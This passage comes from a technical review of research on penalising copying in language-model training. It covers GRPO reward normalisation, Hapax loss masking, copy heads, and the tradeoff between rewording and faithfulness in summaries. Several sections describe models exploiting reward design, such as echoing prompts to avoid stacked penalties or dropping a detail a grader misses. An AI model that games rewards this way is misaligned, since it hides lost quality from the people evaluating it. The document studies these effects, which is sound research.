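advantageᵢ = −β · (Oᵢ − mean(O)) / (β · std(O) + ε) ≈ −(Oᵢ − mean(O)) / std(O)

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive this for a penalty on needlessly long reasoning, and the algebra is the same for overlap. Suppose the three answers about the lease form one group and the grader accepts them all:

| Answer | Advantage, β = 0.3 | Advantage, β = 0.003 | β = 0.3, without the division |
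|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | −1.34 | −1.34 | −0.17 |
| Rephrased, keeps "written" | +0.27 | +0.27 | +0.03 |
| Rephrased, drops "written" | +1.07 | +1.07 | +0.13 |

Even when the penalty is a hundred times weaker, training discourages the quotation just as strongly and still gives the biggest boost to the answer that lost the detail.

Gwak and Ritter (2026) describe the same effect in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, for a bonus based on the model's confidence. The bonus could change a reward by at most 0.05, while right and wrong answers differed by 2, but in a unanimous group it could still produce advantages of ordinary size. They also point out that unanimous answers can all be wrong. In their experiment, the answer counted as correct was the one the model gave most often, but any grader that misses a detail creates the same risk.

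This may help explain why such a small λ had such a large effect in the experiment by Pham and colleagues, who also used GRPO. Average support was 87% before training, so the checker probably accepted every sentence in many groups. In those groups, a λ of 0.071 would have carried as much weight as one of 0.7.

β matters again in groups that mix right and wrong answers. Take eight answers: one correct quotation with an overlap of 1, six correct paraphrases with none, and one wrong answer with none. At a β of 0.3, the quotation's reward is 0.70 and the group's average is 0.84, so training makes a correct answer less likely. With a β below 1/7, or about 0.14, the quotation would be above average. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same problem with length penalties: if 15 of 16 answers are correct, correct answers that are longer than average can get negative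 advantages.

The cancellation makes the penalty harder to tune, but β should still have some influence over a whole training run. It did when Chang and colleagues trained a small reasoning model on mathematics with GRPO. Accuracy was 4.0% higher with a penalty coefficient of 0.0002 than with 0.0005, while the reduction in length was 4.4% smaller.

Developers can avoid the cancellation in two ways. One is to train only on groups containing both right and wrong answers, as DAPO does. When Chang and colleagues switched to DAPO, it reached the same accuracy and length as GRPO in far fewer steps, but they credit this speed to another feature of DAPO, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of the cancellation. The other way is to leave out the division, as Dr. GRPO does. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this variant because the division also exaggerates advantages in nearly unanimous groups.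 *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of a model's writing when the reward was noisy.

Without the division, a weak penalty has a small effect, but the answer without "written" still scores higher, as the last column of the table shows. Only a grader that detects the omission can reverse this order.

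When every answer is wrong, the penalty also favours whichever one copies least, or one that attempts nothing. Li and Shi trained agents with a penalty for forbidden actions and no reward for completing the task, and task success fell to zero in every run.

### Penalties that led to echoing

Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, report a case in which penalties, including one against echoing the prompt, seem to have pushed a model towards echoing. They trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, to write posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky. The reward, typically 0.1 to 0.8, was higher the more a post resembled successful past posts. They then added penalties for several faults:

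| Fault | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Echoing the prompt | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Writing nearly the same post as others in the group | 0.1 |
| Repeating phrases within a post | 0.15 to 0.2 |
| Obvious patterns, such as one word over and over | 0.2 |
| Empty posts | 0.2 |

A post could incur several penalties at once, and according to Krishnan and Evans, the total could reach 2.8, several times the largest typical reward. The model began to echo its prompts, then the instructions it received with every article, then other familiar text. They explain this behavior as the safest strategy, since anything creative risked several penalties.

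A penalty on echoing can fail to prevent it because GRPO-style training compares answers only with others in the same group. An echo that incurs one penalty can still rank above an original post that incurs three, and when the penalties are this large, differences in quality hardly affect the ranking.

Krishnan and Evans fixed the problem by cutting the penalties by 60–75%, to a maximum total of 0.85. They also recommend that stacked penalties never exceed half of the typical positive reward. But their figures are inconsistent. Half of the typical reward is at most 0.4, so the reduced penalties can still exceed this limit. They also give 0.85 as the total that caused the original problem. The penalties in the table add up to between 0.85 and 1.0, which suggests that the table shows the reduced values and that the paper never lists the original ones.

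The evidence has other weaknesses. Krishnan and Evans tested one model on six prompts and describe the improvements as qualitative observations. They ran no experiments that changed one component at a time. They also reworded the standing instructions, which the model had seen in the same form throughout training, and that change alone could have reduced the echoing. The model had already collapsed into producing only the article's title and link before they added the penalty for similar posts. The case shows that a model can echo despite a penalty against echoing, but it doesn't show that the penalties caused the echoing.

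## Does training against copying damage a model's abilities?

Induction heads, the attention heads that copy from context, form at about the same time as a model becomes much better at using its context. Olsson and colleagues suggested that these heads underlie in-context learning in general, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. If so, training a model not to copy could also damage this broader ability.

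In the most direct test so far, Şahin and colleagues trained a model from scratch with much less incentive to copy. They call their method Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model was much worse than a normally trained model at tasks that require repeating something from the prompt, but about as good at tasks that require producing something new.

### Withholding credit for copying

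Hapax uses loss masking to leave out the 31.7% of training tokens that complete a pair of tokens already seen in the context. The loss is the average over the remaining tokens:

L = −(1/|U|) Σ_{t ∈ U} log p(xₜ | x₍<t₎)

Here U is the set of unmasked positions. In the text "The drug lowered blood pressure. The drug lowered heart rate," Hapax masks the second "drug" and the second "lowered" because "The drug" and "drug lowered" have both occurred before. The second "The" stays in the loss because, as Şahin and colleagues explain, an induction head couldn't have predicted the first token of a repeated phrase. The model still reads the masked words as input.

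Unlike the unlikelihood loss, Hapax has no term that penalizes copying. The model's predictions of repeated phrases don't affect the loss, whether they are right or wrong.

But the model still learns that repeats are unlikely. Suppose a story has mentioned Aunt Sally and the word "Aunt" comes up again. In nine out of ten such stories, the next word is "Sally", and in the tenth it is "Mary". A normally trained model learns from all ten cases to give "Sally" a probability of about 0.9. Hapax masks the nine "Sally" cases, so only the "Mary" case counts toward the loss. To reduce that loss, the model has to move probability to "Mary" from other words, including "Sally". Across the whole training set, the right answer at an unmasked position never repeats an earlier pair, so the loss is lowest when the model gives every token that would repeat one a probability of zero.

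Withholding credit can therefore act much like a punishment. This fits a result from Şahin and colleagues, who gave the model Wikipedia passages twice and asked it to finish the second copy. Its accuracy rose early in training and then fell. They think the model had a growing incentive not to repeat natural text.

### What the model could no longer copy

The main copying test used 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 of them again. The model had to supply the last one. Şahin and colleagues compared a normal model with one billion parameters, a Hapax model of the same size, and a control in which they masked the same number of tokens at random. These are the results after 5,000 of the 19,900 training steps:

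| Training | Correct copies | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random masking | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| Hapax | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Masking random tokens made almost no difference, so the loss of copying came from which tokens Hapax masked, not how many. The random-masking run stopped at 5,000 steps, but the normal model had already learned to copy by then. The Hapax model later regained some copying, but its accuracy at the end of training was 66% below the normal model's.

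Validation loss rose sharply, from 2.67 for the normal model to 3.76 for the Hapax model, which means the Hapax model gave the correct token about a third as much probability on average. But the validation text is full of repeated phrases, which the Hapax model has learned not to predict. Where copying from an earlier match wouldn't help, its loss was lower than the normal model's.

Şahin and colleagues then tested 28 extractive tasks, in which the answer is somewhere in the input. Each prompt contained five solved examples and a new case. The two models differed significantly on 24 of the tasks, and the normal model did better on 23 of those. Some of the results:

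| Task | Normal | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of three words | 94.9% | 19.1% |
| Pick the last of three words | 65.6% | 46.5% |
| Find the person named in a text | 72.0% | 19.9% |
| Find the organisation named in a text | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Answer a question from a passage | 14.5% | 5.4% |

The last three tasks most resemble what people ask a model to do with a document. The Hapax model's accuracy on each was between a quarter and two fifths of the normal model's.

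### Tasks whose answers are not in the prompt

Abstractive tasks require the model to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt. For example, a prompt might pair Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then give Egypt, and the correct answer is Cairo. On 34 tasks of this kind, the Hapax model averaged 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%.

Even these prompts sometimes allow copying. In a task that asks which instrument a musician plays, only four answers are possible, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran every task again with examples that never included the right answer. On the instrument task, the normal model fell from 23.9% to zero, so it had apparently been copying instruments from the examples without knowing who played what. The averages for each type of task:

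| Tasks | Normal | Hapax | Normal, answer kept out | Hapax, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and capitals | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| General knowledge | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering whole sentences | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

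When the examples don't contain the answer, the Hapax model scores 22.1% and the normal model scores 15.1%. Şahin and colleagues conclude that part of the normal model's usual score comes from copying, and that other kinds of in-context learning can develop without copying.

The second test, however, favours any model that avoids repeating words from the prompt. The clearest case is sentiment, where the model labels a sentence as positive or negative. If the right answer is "positive" and the examples can't include it, all five examples must say "negative". A model that copies will nearly always be wrong, while one that avoids repetition can get the answer by elimination. The normal model scored 2.7% on this task and the Hapax model 36.8%.

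With standard prompts, where both labels usually appear, the order reversed. The normal model scored 64.6% and the Hapax model 17.4%, far worse than guessing. The right label was already in the prompt, and Hapax had trained the model not to expect repeats. The same problem probably explains most of the fall from 39.2% to 9.4% on whole-sentence tasks, two of which require choosing from a short list of labels. A developer who penalised overlap with the prompt could cause similar errors in any task where the user lists the permitted answers.

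The rows for word forms and translation are better evidence that the model kept its other abilities. Answers to these tasks rarely recur, so keeping them out of the examples barely changed the results, and the Hapax model scored higher with or without them. It formed the past tense correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the normal model. It may have benefited from not copying wrong answers from the examples, but that is a real advantage when the right answer is new.

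A stricter version of Hapax did more harm. It also masked near-matches, such as "National" with and without a leading space, which removed 52.5% of the training tokens from the loss. The model's average on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9% with standard prompts and 12.8% with the answer kept out, both below the normal model's scores. Translation was an exception, rising to 7.9%. Şahin and colleagues acknowledge that masking this much text may remove useful training unrelated to copying.

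The main results come from one training run per method. Two further pairs of runs, with different random seeds and on different hardware, showed the same pattern, as did a larger pair with 2.8 billion parameters. In the larger pair, the Hapax model scored 25.2% with standard prompts, against 23.0% for the normal one, and 30.3% against 18.4% with the answer kept out. These are still very small models by current standards, and many of their scores are low. Most of the tasks also have answers of a word or two, so the results provide little evidence about long summaries or step-by-step reasoning.

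### Fewer induction heads

The training also changed the models internally. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 attention heads at some point scored above 80% on prefix matching, the attention pattern typical of induction heads, compared with only one in the Hapax model. The Hapax model also lacked the sudden burst of induction heads early in training, and its prefix matching developed gradually.

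Some of the remaining heads seem to have begun suppressing repeats instead of promoting them. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the Hapax model, six made the matching token less likely, compared with two in the normal model. This fits the "Aunt Sally" example, because when repeats are never the right answer, a head that finds the earlier match is useful for ruling it out.

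Other heads that matter for in-context learning developed much as usual. These include concept induction heads, which copy meanings, and function vector heads, which carry information about the task shown in the examples. Disabling the function vector heads still hurt the Hapax model's performance on abstractive tasks.

Olsson and colleagues' measure of how much a model gains from a longer context improved suddenly during the normal model's training but got worse during the Hapax model's. When Şahin and colleagues left out tokens that a model could copy, the normal model's sudden improvement disappeared. The measure mostly tracks copying, so a developer who relied on it would overestimate the damage from training against copying.

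The Hapax model also repeated itself less. Şahin and colleagues gave each model the first 20 tokens of various texts and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate 100 continuations for fluency. It rated 84% of the normal model's continuations as not fluent, and in the published examples that model gets stuck repeating itself early on. It rated the Hapax model's continuations as somewhat fluent much more often. These ratings don't measure accuracy.

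### Penalising the attention pattern

Before settling on Hapax, Şahin and colleagues tried to penalise prefix matching directly by adding the heads' prefix-matching scores to the loss. The scores fell, but the model could still copy random sequences because it had learned to read the same information from the neighbouring position. When they instead reset the weights of each induction head as it formed, a small model formed about three times as many. As long as copying reduces the loss, training tends to produce another mechanism for it.

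This affects how to interpret an earlier experiment. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, wanted to know why language models become worse at predicting human reading times after a certain point in training. They suspected the sudden appearance of specialised attention heads, including induction heads. To suppress these, they trained GPT-2 models with only two layers and added a penalty:

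L = ordinary loss + λ · (attention paid to prefix matches)

They calculated the penalty on artificial texts, each a random sequence of tokens repeated until it filled the context. With λ at 0.001 or 0.01, the highest prefix-matching score in each model stayed close to zero throughout training. The models also gained less from having more context, as measured by the difference in loss between early and late tokens.

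The penalty had mixed effects on how well the models predicted reading times. At the end of training, the penalised models did worse than a normal model on one of the four datasets at both penalty strengths, and on a second only at the weaker strength. A similar penalty on attention between grammatically related words worked better.

The experiment shows that a penalty can suppress the usual attention pattern, but Aoyama and Wilcox didn't directly test whether the models lost the ability to copy. The prefix-matching test also uses repeated random tokens, like the texts in the penalty. When Şahin and colleagues tried a penalty on artificial text, their model adapted to that text and went on copying natural language as before. The two-layer models benefited less from context, which suggests that they did lose some ability to copy, perhaps because such a small network has fewer other ways to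 do it.

### Helping a model copy

Godey and Artzi made the opposite change and gave models an extra component for copying. Their Copy-Paste Language Models are unrelated to CopyPasteLLM, a system for answering questions from documents.

In an ordinary model, the last step is an output layer that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Even if an induction head has found the right word to copy, the word still has to get its score from that layer. The new component, the copy head, points to a position in the context instead. At each step:

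1. The copy head compares the current position with every earlier one, as an attention head does, and divides a total weight of 1 among them.
2. It adds up the weights of all positions that hold the same token. If "sixty" occurs twice in a lease, with weights of 0.5 and 0.4, it gets a copy probability of 0.9.
3. The output layer gives a probability c to a special copy token, which controls how much the copy head contributes.
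4. The copy head can hand the decision back. It gives a probability s to a "sink", which stands for finding nothing suitable in the context.

The final probability of a token v combines the two sources:

p(v) = (1 − λ) · p_output(v) + λ · p_copy(v), where λ = c · (1 − s)

If c is 0.6 and s is 0.1, λ is 0.54. If the output layer alone would give "sixty" a probability of 0.2, the combined probability is 0.46 × 0.2 + 0.54 × 0.9, or about 0.58. The model learns when copying helps by training on the ordinary loss, without rewards for copying or labels that mark what to copy.

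Godey and Artzi trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with three designs. In the first, attention covers the whole context. In the second, it covers only the latest 256 tokens, and the third mixes the two kinds of layer. They then fine-tuned the models on instructions and responses and tested them on mathematics and code. Each cell shows the score without and with the copy head:

| Test | Full attention | Mixed | Latest 256 tokens |
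|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, two easiest levels | 13.9 → 17.5 | 16.5 → 17.4 | 7.2 → 16.4 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 28.9 → 33.1 | 27.9 → 30.4 | 18.6 → 25.2 |
| HumanEval, code | 20.4 → 21.1 | 19.8 → 22.1 | 15.4 → 19.2 |
| MBPP, code | 16.9 → 17.5 | 19.0 → 17.4 | 16.1 → 20.8 |

The mathematics scores are the estimated percentage of problems for which at least one of four attempts is right, and the code scores are the same measure with ten attempts. Godey and Artzi expected gains in both areas because step-by-step solutions and programs constantly reuse earlier numbers and names.

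The largest gains are in the last column, but in those models the copy head also gives access to text that attention can't reach. The full-attention models are a better test of copying itself. They improved by about four points in mathematics and less than one in code, which is small enough to be chance.

Retrieval from long contexts improved more. In one test, Godey and Artzi hid a seven-digit number in up to 64,000 tokens of filler and asked models without the instruction training to retrieve it. The copy head raised accuracy from 49.7% to 54.8% with full attention, from 58.2% to 83.6% with the mixed design, and from 14.3% to 99.4% with attention limited to 256 tokens. However, the full-attention models failed completely at 16,000 tokens and beyond, at least four times the length they were trained on, with or without the copy head.

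The copy head also helped with TREC, a test in which the model classifies questions using labels from the prompt. Hapax did the most damage on this kind of task. Before instruction training, the copy head raised TREC scores by 16 to 29 points, depending on the design. After instruction training, though, the full-attention model scored lower with the copy head (8.0) than without it (15.5).

Results for summaries were mixed. The tests covered government reports, meetings, and groups of news articles:

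| Model | Government reports | Meetings | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, before instruction training | 16.6 → 11.0 | 7.8 → 6.2 | 11.1 → 13.2 |
| Full attention, after | 22.2 → 24.7 | 20.5 → 19.8 | 19.0 → 22.5 |
| Mixed, before | 10.5 → 15.9 | 4.7 → 10.9 | 10.0 → 15.1 |
| Mixed, after | 22.1 → 24.8 | 20.2 → 19.0 | 14.8 → 18.0 |
| Latest 256 tokens, before | 5.5 → 9.1 | 5.6 → 11.1 | 8.1 → 12.1 |
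| Latest 256 tokens, after | 13.7 → 18.6 | 19.3 → 20.5 | 12.4 → 14.7 |

After instruction training, all three designs did better on reports and news, but two did slightly worse on meetings. These scores measure how closely a summary's words match a reference summary's, so they don't show whether the copy head made summaries more faithful.

### Why opposite changes can both help

Most of the copy head's benefit seems to come from a stronger training signal rather than from copying. A model learns from corrections that pass back from its output layer to the rest of the network. In the smallest models, that layer compresses corrections for 49,152 possible tokens into 576 numbers, and Godey and Artzi found that over 99% of the signal, measured by its size, is lost. The copy head chooses among earlier positions, which are far fewer than the tokens in the vocabulary, so much more of its signal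 reaches the rest of the network.

They tested this explanation in two ways, both on small models. First, they kept the copy head but stopped its corrections from reaching the rest of the network. The model could still copy, but it kept only about a quarter of the improvement in loss. Second, they trained models that read and write single bytes, with a vocabulary of 257, so that the output layer no longer loses any of the signal. The copy head was still active in these models, but it brought no improvement. In the main models, the copy head even improved predictions of tokens the model was very unlikely to copy.

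Extra training on copying doesn't have the same effect. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) mixed short copying exercises into the training text of models with up to one billion parameters. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in the same or reverse order. The exercises were frequent at first and tapered to none by the end of training.

In models of the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than usual, but scores on standard tests hardly changed. At one billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on a set of simple tasks taught by example and had the lowest perplexity (14.1, versus 14.9 for the models trained with exercises). Part of that gap may be because the exercises replaced some of the natural text.

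The number of induction heads is also a poor predictor of how well a model copies. On a test with 128 random tokens, the models with a copy head had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet they copied better. Hapax also reduced the number, but copying became much worse.

Hapax and the copy head can both raise scores because they reduce different errors. A model can copy from the prompt when the answer isn't there, as the normal model did when it named the wrong instrument, or fail to copy when the answer is there, as when it fails to retrieve a number buried in a long text. Hapax reduces the first error by making the model less likely to repeat anything, which makes the second error much more common. The copy head reduces the second error without necessarily increasing the first, because the model learns when to use it.

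The two sets of tests also barely overlap. Godey and Artzi measured multi-step mathematics, code and long documents, whereas Şahin and colleagues mostly measured short answers. A Hapax model might do badly at mathematics because it avoids repeating the numbers in the problem, but Şahin and colleagues didn't test this. Both methods apply from the start of training. A penalty added later acts on a model that already has induction heads, and could change how often the model copies without removing its ability to copy.

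## Does rewarding new wording make summaries less faithful?

Early neural summarisers copied far more than people do. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Paulus and colleagues, 2018) compares human summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles with those of a well-known early model, the pointer-generator network. Only 6% of the 3-grams in the model's summaries were new, meaning that they did not occur in the article, compared with 70% in the human summaries.

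A summariser that only joins sentences copied from the source can't condense several of them into one, and its summaries often read badly because the sentences come from different contexts. Developers therefore began to reward new wording, and summaries did come to contain more new phrases. But later experiments with human judges found that summaries with more new wording also tend to contain more factual errors. How many more depends heavily on the model's training data.

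### A reward for new phrases

Kryściński and colleagues trained a summariser by reinforcement learning with a reward for novelty:

novelty = (new n-grams in the summary ÷ all n-grams in the summary) × (length of the summary ÷ length of the human summary)

Both counts include each distinct n-gram once, and the experiments used 3-grams. The first factor is roughly one minus the overlap rate, so this reward is another form of overlap penalty. The second factor stops the model from earning a high score with a very short summary.

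The full reward was 0.9 times ROUGE-L plus 0.1 times novelty. ROUGE scores measure how much of its wording a summary shares with a human one. With these weights, nine points of novelty are worth as much as one point of ROUGE-L. The results for the same model with and without the novelty reward were:

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | New 3-grams | New 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE only | 41.0 | 16.6 | 38.1 | 24.2% | 32.5% |
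| ROUGE and novelty | 40.6 | 15.8 | 38.1 | 39.9% | 50.6% |

The share of new 3-grams rose by about two thirds, while ROUGE fell slightly. Five people rated 100 summaries from the final system, which had an extra language model to help with phrasing. They gave it 6.35 out of 10 for readability, slightly below the pointer-generator's 6.76, and rated the two systems about the same for relevance.

Kryściński and colleagues did not measure faithfulness. ROUGE doesn't capture it, and an invented phrase can raise the novelty score just as a good paraphrase can. When they inserted random words into an ordinary model's summaries as a baseline, the share of new 3-grams rose from 25.4% to 26.5%. In their example of the system's output, two of the three sentences begin with "new:", which probably raises the novelty score without rewording anything.

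### Early signs of a tradeoff

In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) asked people whether sentences from several summarisers were faithful to the source. They left out sentences that copied a source sentence or an unbroken part of one. Such sentences made up about 70% of the pointer-generator's output on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

Judges called the remaining sentences faithful 64–95% of the time for systems trained on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, and 39–61% of the time for systems trained on XSum, a collection of BBC articles. Nearly all the 3-grams in the remaining sentences from the XSum systems were new.

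However, the pattern did not hold within the CNN and Daily Mail group. The pointer-generator's sentences had 13% new 3-grams and a faithfulness score of 70%. BERTSum, a newer system built on a pretrained language model, had 39% new 3-grams and a score of 95%. A better model can evidently reword more and make fewer mistakes.

XSum is unusual because each "summary" is the article's own opening sentence, which the model doesn't see and which often contains facts that the rest of the article never repeats. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that almost 77% of XSum's human summaries contain unsupported content. A model trained on these summaries learns to reword and to invent at the same time, so comparing XSum with other datasets can't show how much of the unfaithfulness comes from rewording.

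### Changing the wording without changing the model

To isolate the effect of wording, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, kept each model fixed and applied a context-overlap penalty during decoding. Each copied fragment multiplies the summary's probability by a discount:

discount = 2^(−f²/h²)

Here f is the length of the copied fragment and h sets the strength of the penalty. With h at 4, a four-word fragment halves the summary's score and an eight-word fragment divides it by 16. With h at 2, a four-word fragment divides it by 16. The decoder searches for the summary with the highest score after all the penalties.

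Because the penalty squares the length of each copied fragment, one long fragment lowers the score much more than the same number of words copied separately. With h at 4, ten separate copied words divide the score by about 1.5, while a single ten-word fragment divides it by about 76. Unlike n-gram blocking, the penalty still lets the model copy a long name if the model assigns it a high enough probability. Dreyer and colleagues also inverted the discount to reward copying.

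They applied these settings to four versions of BART, a summarisation model. One was trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, one on XSum, and two on Multi-News, in which a professional editor summarises a group of articles. The input was cut to 800 words for one Multi-News version and 500 for the other. The 17 combinations of model and setting produced 600 summaries each, or 10,200 in all. Three people judged one randomly chosen sentence from each summary against the source.

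The researchers measured new wording with a score called MINT. It is one minus the harmonic mean of five overlap measures: the shares of copied 1-, 2-, 3- and 4-grams, and the share of the summary's words that occur in the same order in the source, even with gaps. A summary made of source sentences in their original order scores 0%. Each cell below gives the share of factual sentences, with the MINT score in brackets:

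| Training data | Copying rewarded | No change | Mild penalty (h = 4) | Strong penalty (h = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 94.8% (10) | 91.2% (18) | 87.0% (44) | 76.7% (71) |
| Multi-News, 800 words | 82.2% (27) | 73.5% (37) | 68.5% (56) | 53.5% (76) |
| Multi-News, 500 words | 73.5% (34) | 66.5% (46) | 59.7% (62) | 46.5% (80) |
| XSum | 51.7% (75) | 45.3% (81) | 43.7% (84) | 40.7% (88) |

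Factuality fell at every step in every row. From one end of each row to the other, it fell by about three points for every ten-point rise in MINT for the CNN and Daily Mail model, and by about six points for the Multi-News models.

One of the paper's examples shows how this happens. A newspaper article reported that a panda cub at the National Zoo had made its debut on Wednesday in a five-minute live stream. Two of the three summaries stayed close to the article's wording and were correct. The third, which reworded the article most, wrongly said that the cub was born on Wednesday and that the zoo had streamed the birth.

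With the mild penalty, the share of sentences with errors in the CNN and Daily Mail model's summaries rose by nearly half, from 8.8% to 13.0%. A developer who didn't check the facts would still see an improvement, because ROUGE-L rose slightly, from 41.0 to 41.5, and readers found the penalised summary more informative in 46.5% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 36.5%.

### Why the cost differs

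The models also differed in factuality at the same level of rewording. Dreyer and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's results and read off the factuality at a MINT of 50%. It was 84.4% for the CNN and Daily Mail model, 68.9% and 64.4% for the two Multi-News models, and 56.7% for XSum. (The XSum figure is an extrapolation, since even a stronger reward for copying only brought that model down to 56%.)

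The difference between the Multi-News models is the easiest to interpret. Both trained on the same human summaries, but the 500-word version received less of the source articles. More of the facts in its training summaries were therefore missing from its input, so it learned to generate more unsupported claims.

Faithfulness also depends on the model. In a second set of 4,200 human-judged summaries, BART and an older system called BottomUp had almost the same MINT scores on CNN and Daily Mail articles, at 16.8% and 17.2%. Judges found 91.2% of BART's sentences factual, compared with 67.3% of BottomUp's.

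Dreyer and colleagues argue that factuality scores are misleading unless they take copying into account, because a system can score well by rewording almost nothing. They propose an adjusted score:

adjusted factuality = (2 × factuality + MINT) ÷ 3

In the adjusted score, a gain of two points in new wording, measured by MINT, offsets a loss of one point in factuality. The CNN and Daily Mail model loses about 0.3 points of factuality for each point of MINT it gains, so its adjusted score rises from 66.7 when copying is neither penalized nor rewarded to 74.7 under the strong penalty. But nearly a quarter of the sentences in the strong-penalty summaries, which score highest, contain errors. The Multi-News model, which takes longer inputs, loses almost 0.6 points of factuality for each point of MINT, and its adjusted score is lower under the strong penalty than when copying is rewarded.

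The researchers acknowledge that no weighting is correct in advance. Theirs may be reasonable for comparing research systems, but as a training reward it would favour less accurate summaries from the CNN and Daily Mail model, for the same arithmetical reason that a plain overlap penalty would.

### Rewording without extra errors

If copying makes summaries more faithful, a new method can appear to improve faithfulness just by copying more. Ladhak and colleagues built a control to test for this. They paired news headlines with the first sentences of their articles and divided the pairs into four groups by how much the headline copied. They then trained a BART model on each group, without any technique for improving faithfulness. People judged the outputs for 200 articles.

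The more a control model copied, the more faithful it was: the share of "faithful" judgements rose from 71.8% at a coverage of 50% to 89.2% at 87%. A method improves what Ladhak and colleagues call effective faithfulness only if it beats a control that copies equally often. In this table, the last column is an estimate on a straight line between the two nearest control models:

| Method | Coverage | Faithful | Control at the same coverage |
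|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Training only on supported words | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 68.4% | 86.0% | 83.8% |

Loss truncation leaves out training examples that the model predicts very poorly, since these often contain unsupported content. Loss truncation and training on supported words both scored three to four points higher than ordinary training, but the resulting models also copied more, and neither method beat the control.

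The selector produced summaries that were more faithful and copied less than those from ordinary training. It takes one summary from each of the four control models, discards any that an automatic checker flags as unfaithful, and picks the remaining summary with the most new wording. The checker was trained on human judgements of similar summaries, so the method may work less well where such judgements aren't available.

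When Ladhak and colleagues used the human judgements to choose the summaries, 98.0% of judgements were "faithful" and coverage was only 63.6%. The models could usually produce a faithful rewording, but recognising it was the hard part. Unlike a weighted reward, the selector doesn't let new wording compensate for a detected error.

Another approach is to penalise errors directly. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) examined 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in BART's summaries of XSum articles. The source did not support about 30% of them, but roughly half of those were true. For example, an article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and the summary correctly called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker.

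Such additions are still unfaithful, though a reader may welcome them. Cao and colleagues trained a summariser with a penalty for details that a classifier labelled false. They report that factuality improved while the amount of new wording stayed about the same.

### Do faithfulness metrics favour copied text?

Most developers check faithfulness with automatic metrics because human judgements are slow and expensive. If these metrics score copied text higher than equally accurate paraphrases, a penalty on copying will appear to reduce faithfulness even when the summaries remain accurate.

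There is good evidence that older faithfulness metrics favour copied text. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) tested two, FactCC and DAE, which use trained models to judge whether a source supports a summary. FactCC's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with human judgements and 0.59 with density, which measures the length of copied fragments. For DAE, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76.

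Given two summarisers, density alone identified the one that humans judged more faithful 81% of the time, about as often as DAE did (80%). Among systems that reworded a lot and were still faithful, DAE was right only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers then trained a metric that couldn't rely on density, and it was right 59% of the time on those systems.

The bias is less uniform in newer metrics. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, paraphrase human summaries without changing their meaning. These are the average scores for summaries of European human rights judgments:

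| Metric | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Paraphrasing changed the scores much less for summaries of science fiction stories and computer science papers. Nobody checked every paraphrase by hand, but an automatic test found contradictions in only 0.4% of the sentences paraphrased from the legal summaries. Scores from MiniCheck and UniEval fell by about half when GPT-4o rephrased statements as equivalent negatives, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive".

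Copied text can also hide an existing error from automatic metrics. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, started with summaries that contained known mistakes. For most of the metrics they tested, adding random sentences from the source often raised the score at least as much as correcting the mistake. Some increase is reasonable in a metric that averages over sentences, because the added sentences are accurate, but the summary still contains the mistake.

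GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, was much harder to mislead in this way as a judge of the summaries. But it sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it preferred the unsupported summary in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

This bias can't explain the tradeoff itself, because Dreyer and colleagues, Ladhak and colleagues, and the *FEQA* researchers all used human judges. But human judgements have problems too. In the *FEQA* experiment, agreement between judges was mostly lower for the heavily reworded XSum sentences. In Dreyer and colleagues' main experiment, judges saw only the nine source sentences that a program rated most similar to the summary sentence. If the program missed the relevant passage, which seems more likely after heavy rewording, the judges could have rejected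 an accurate sentence.

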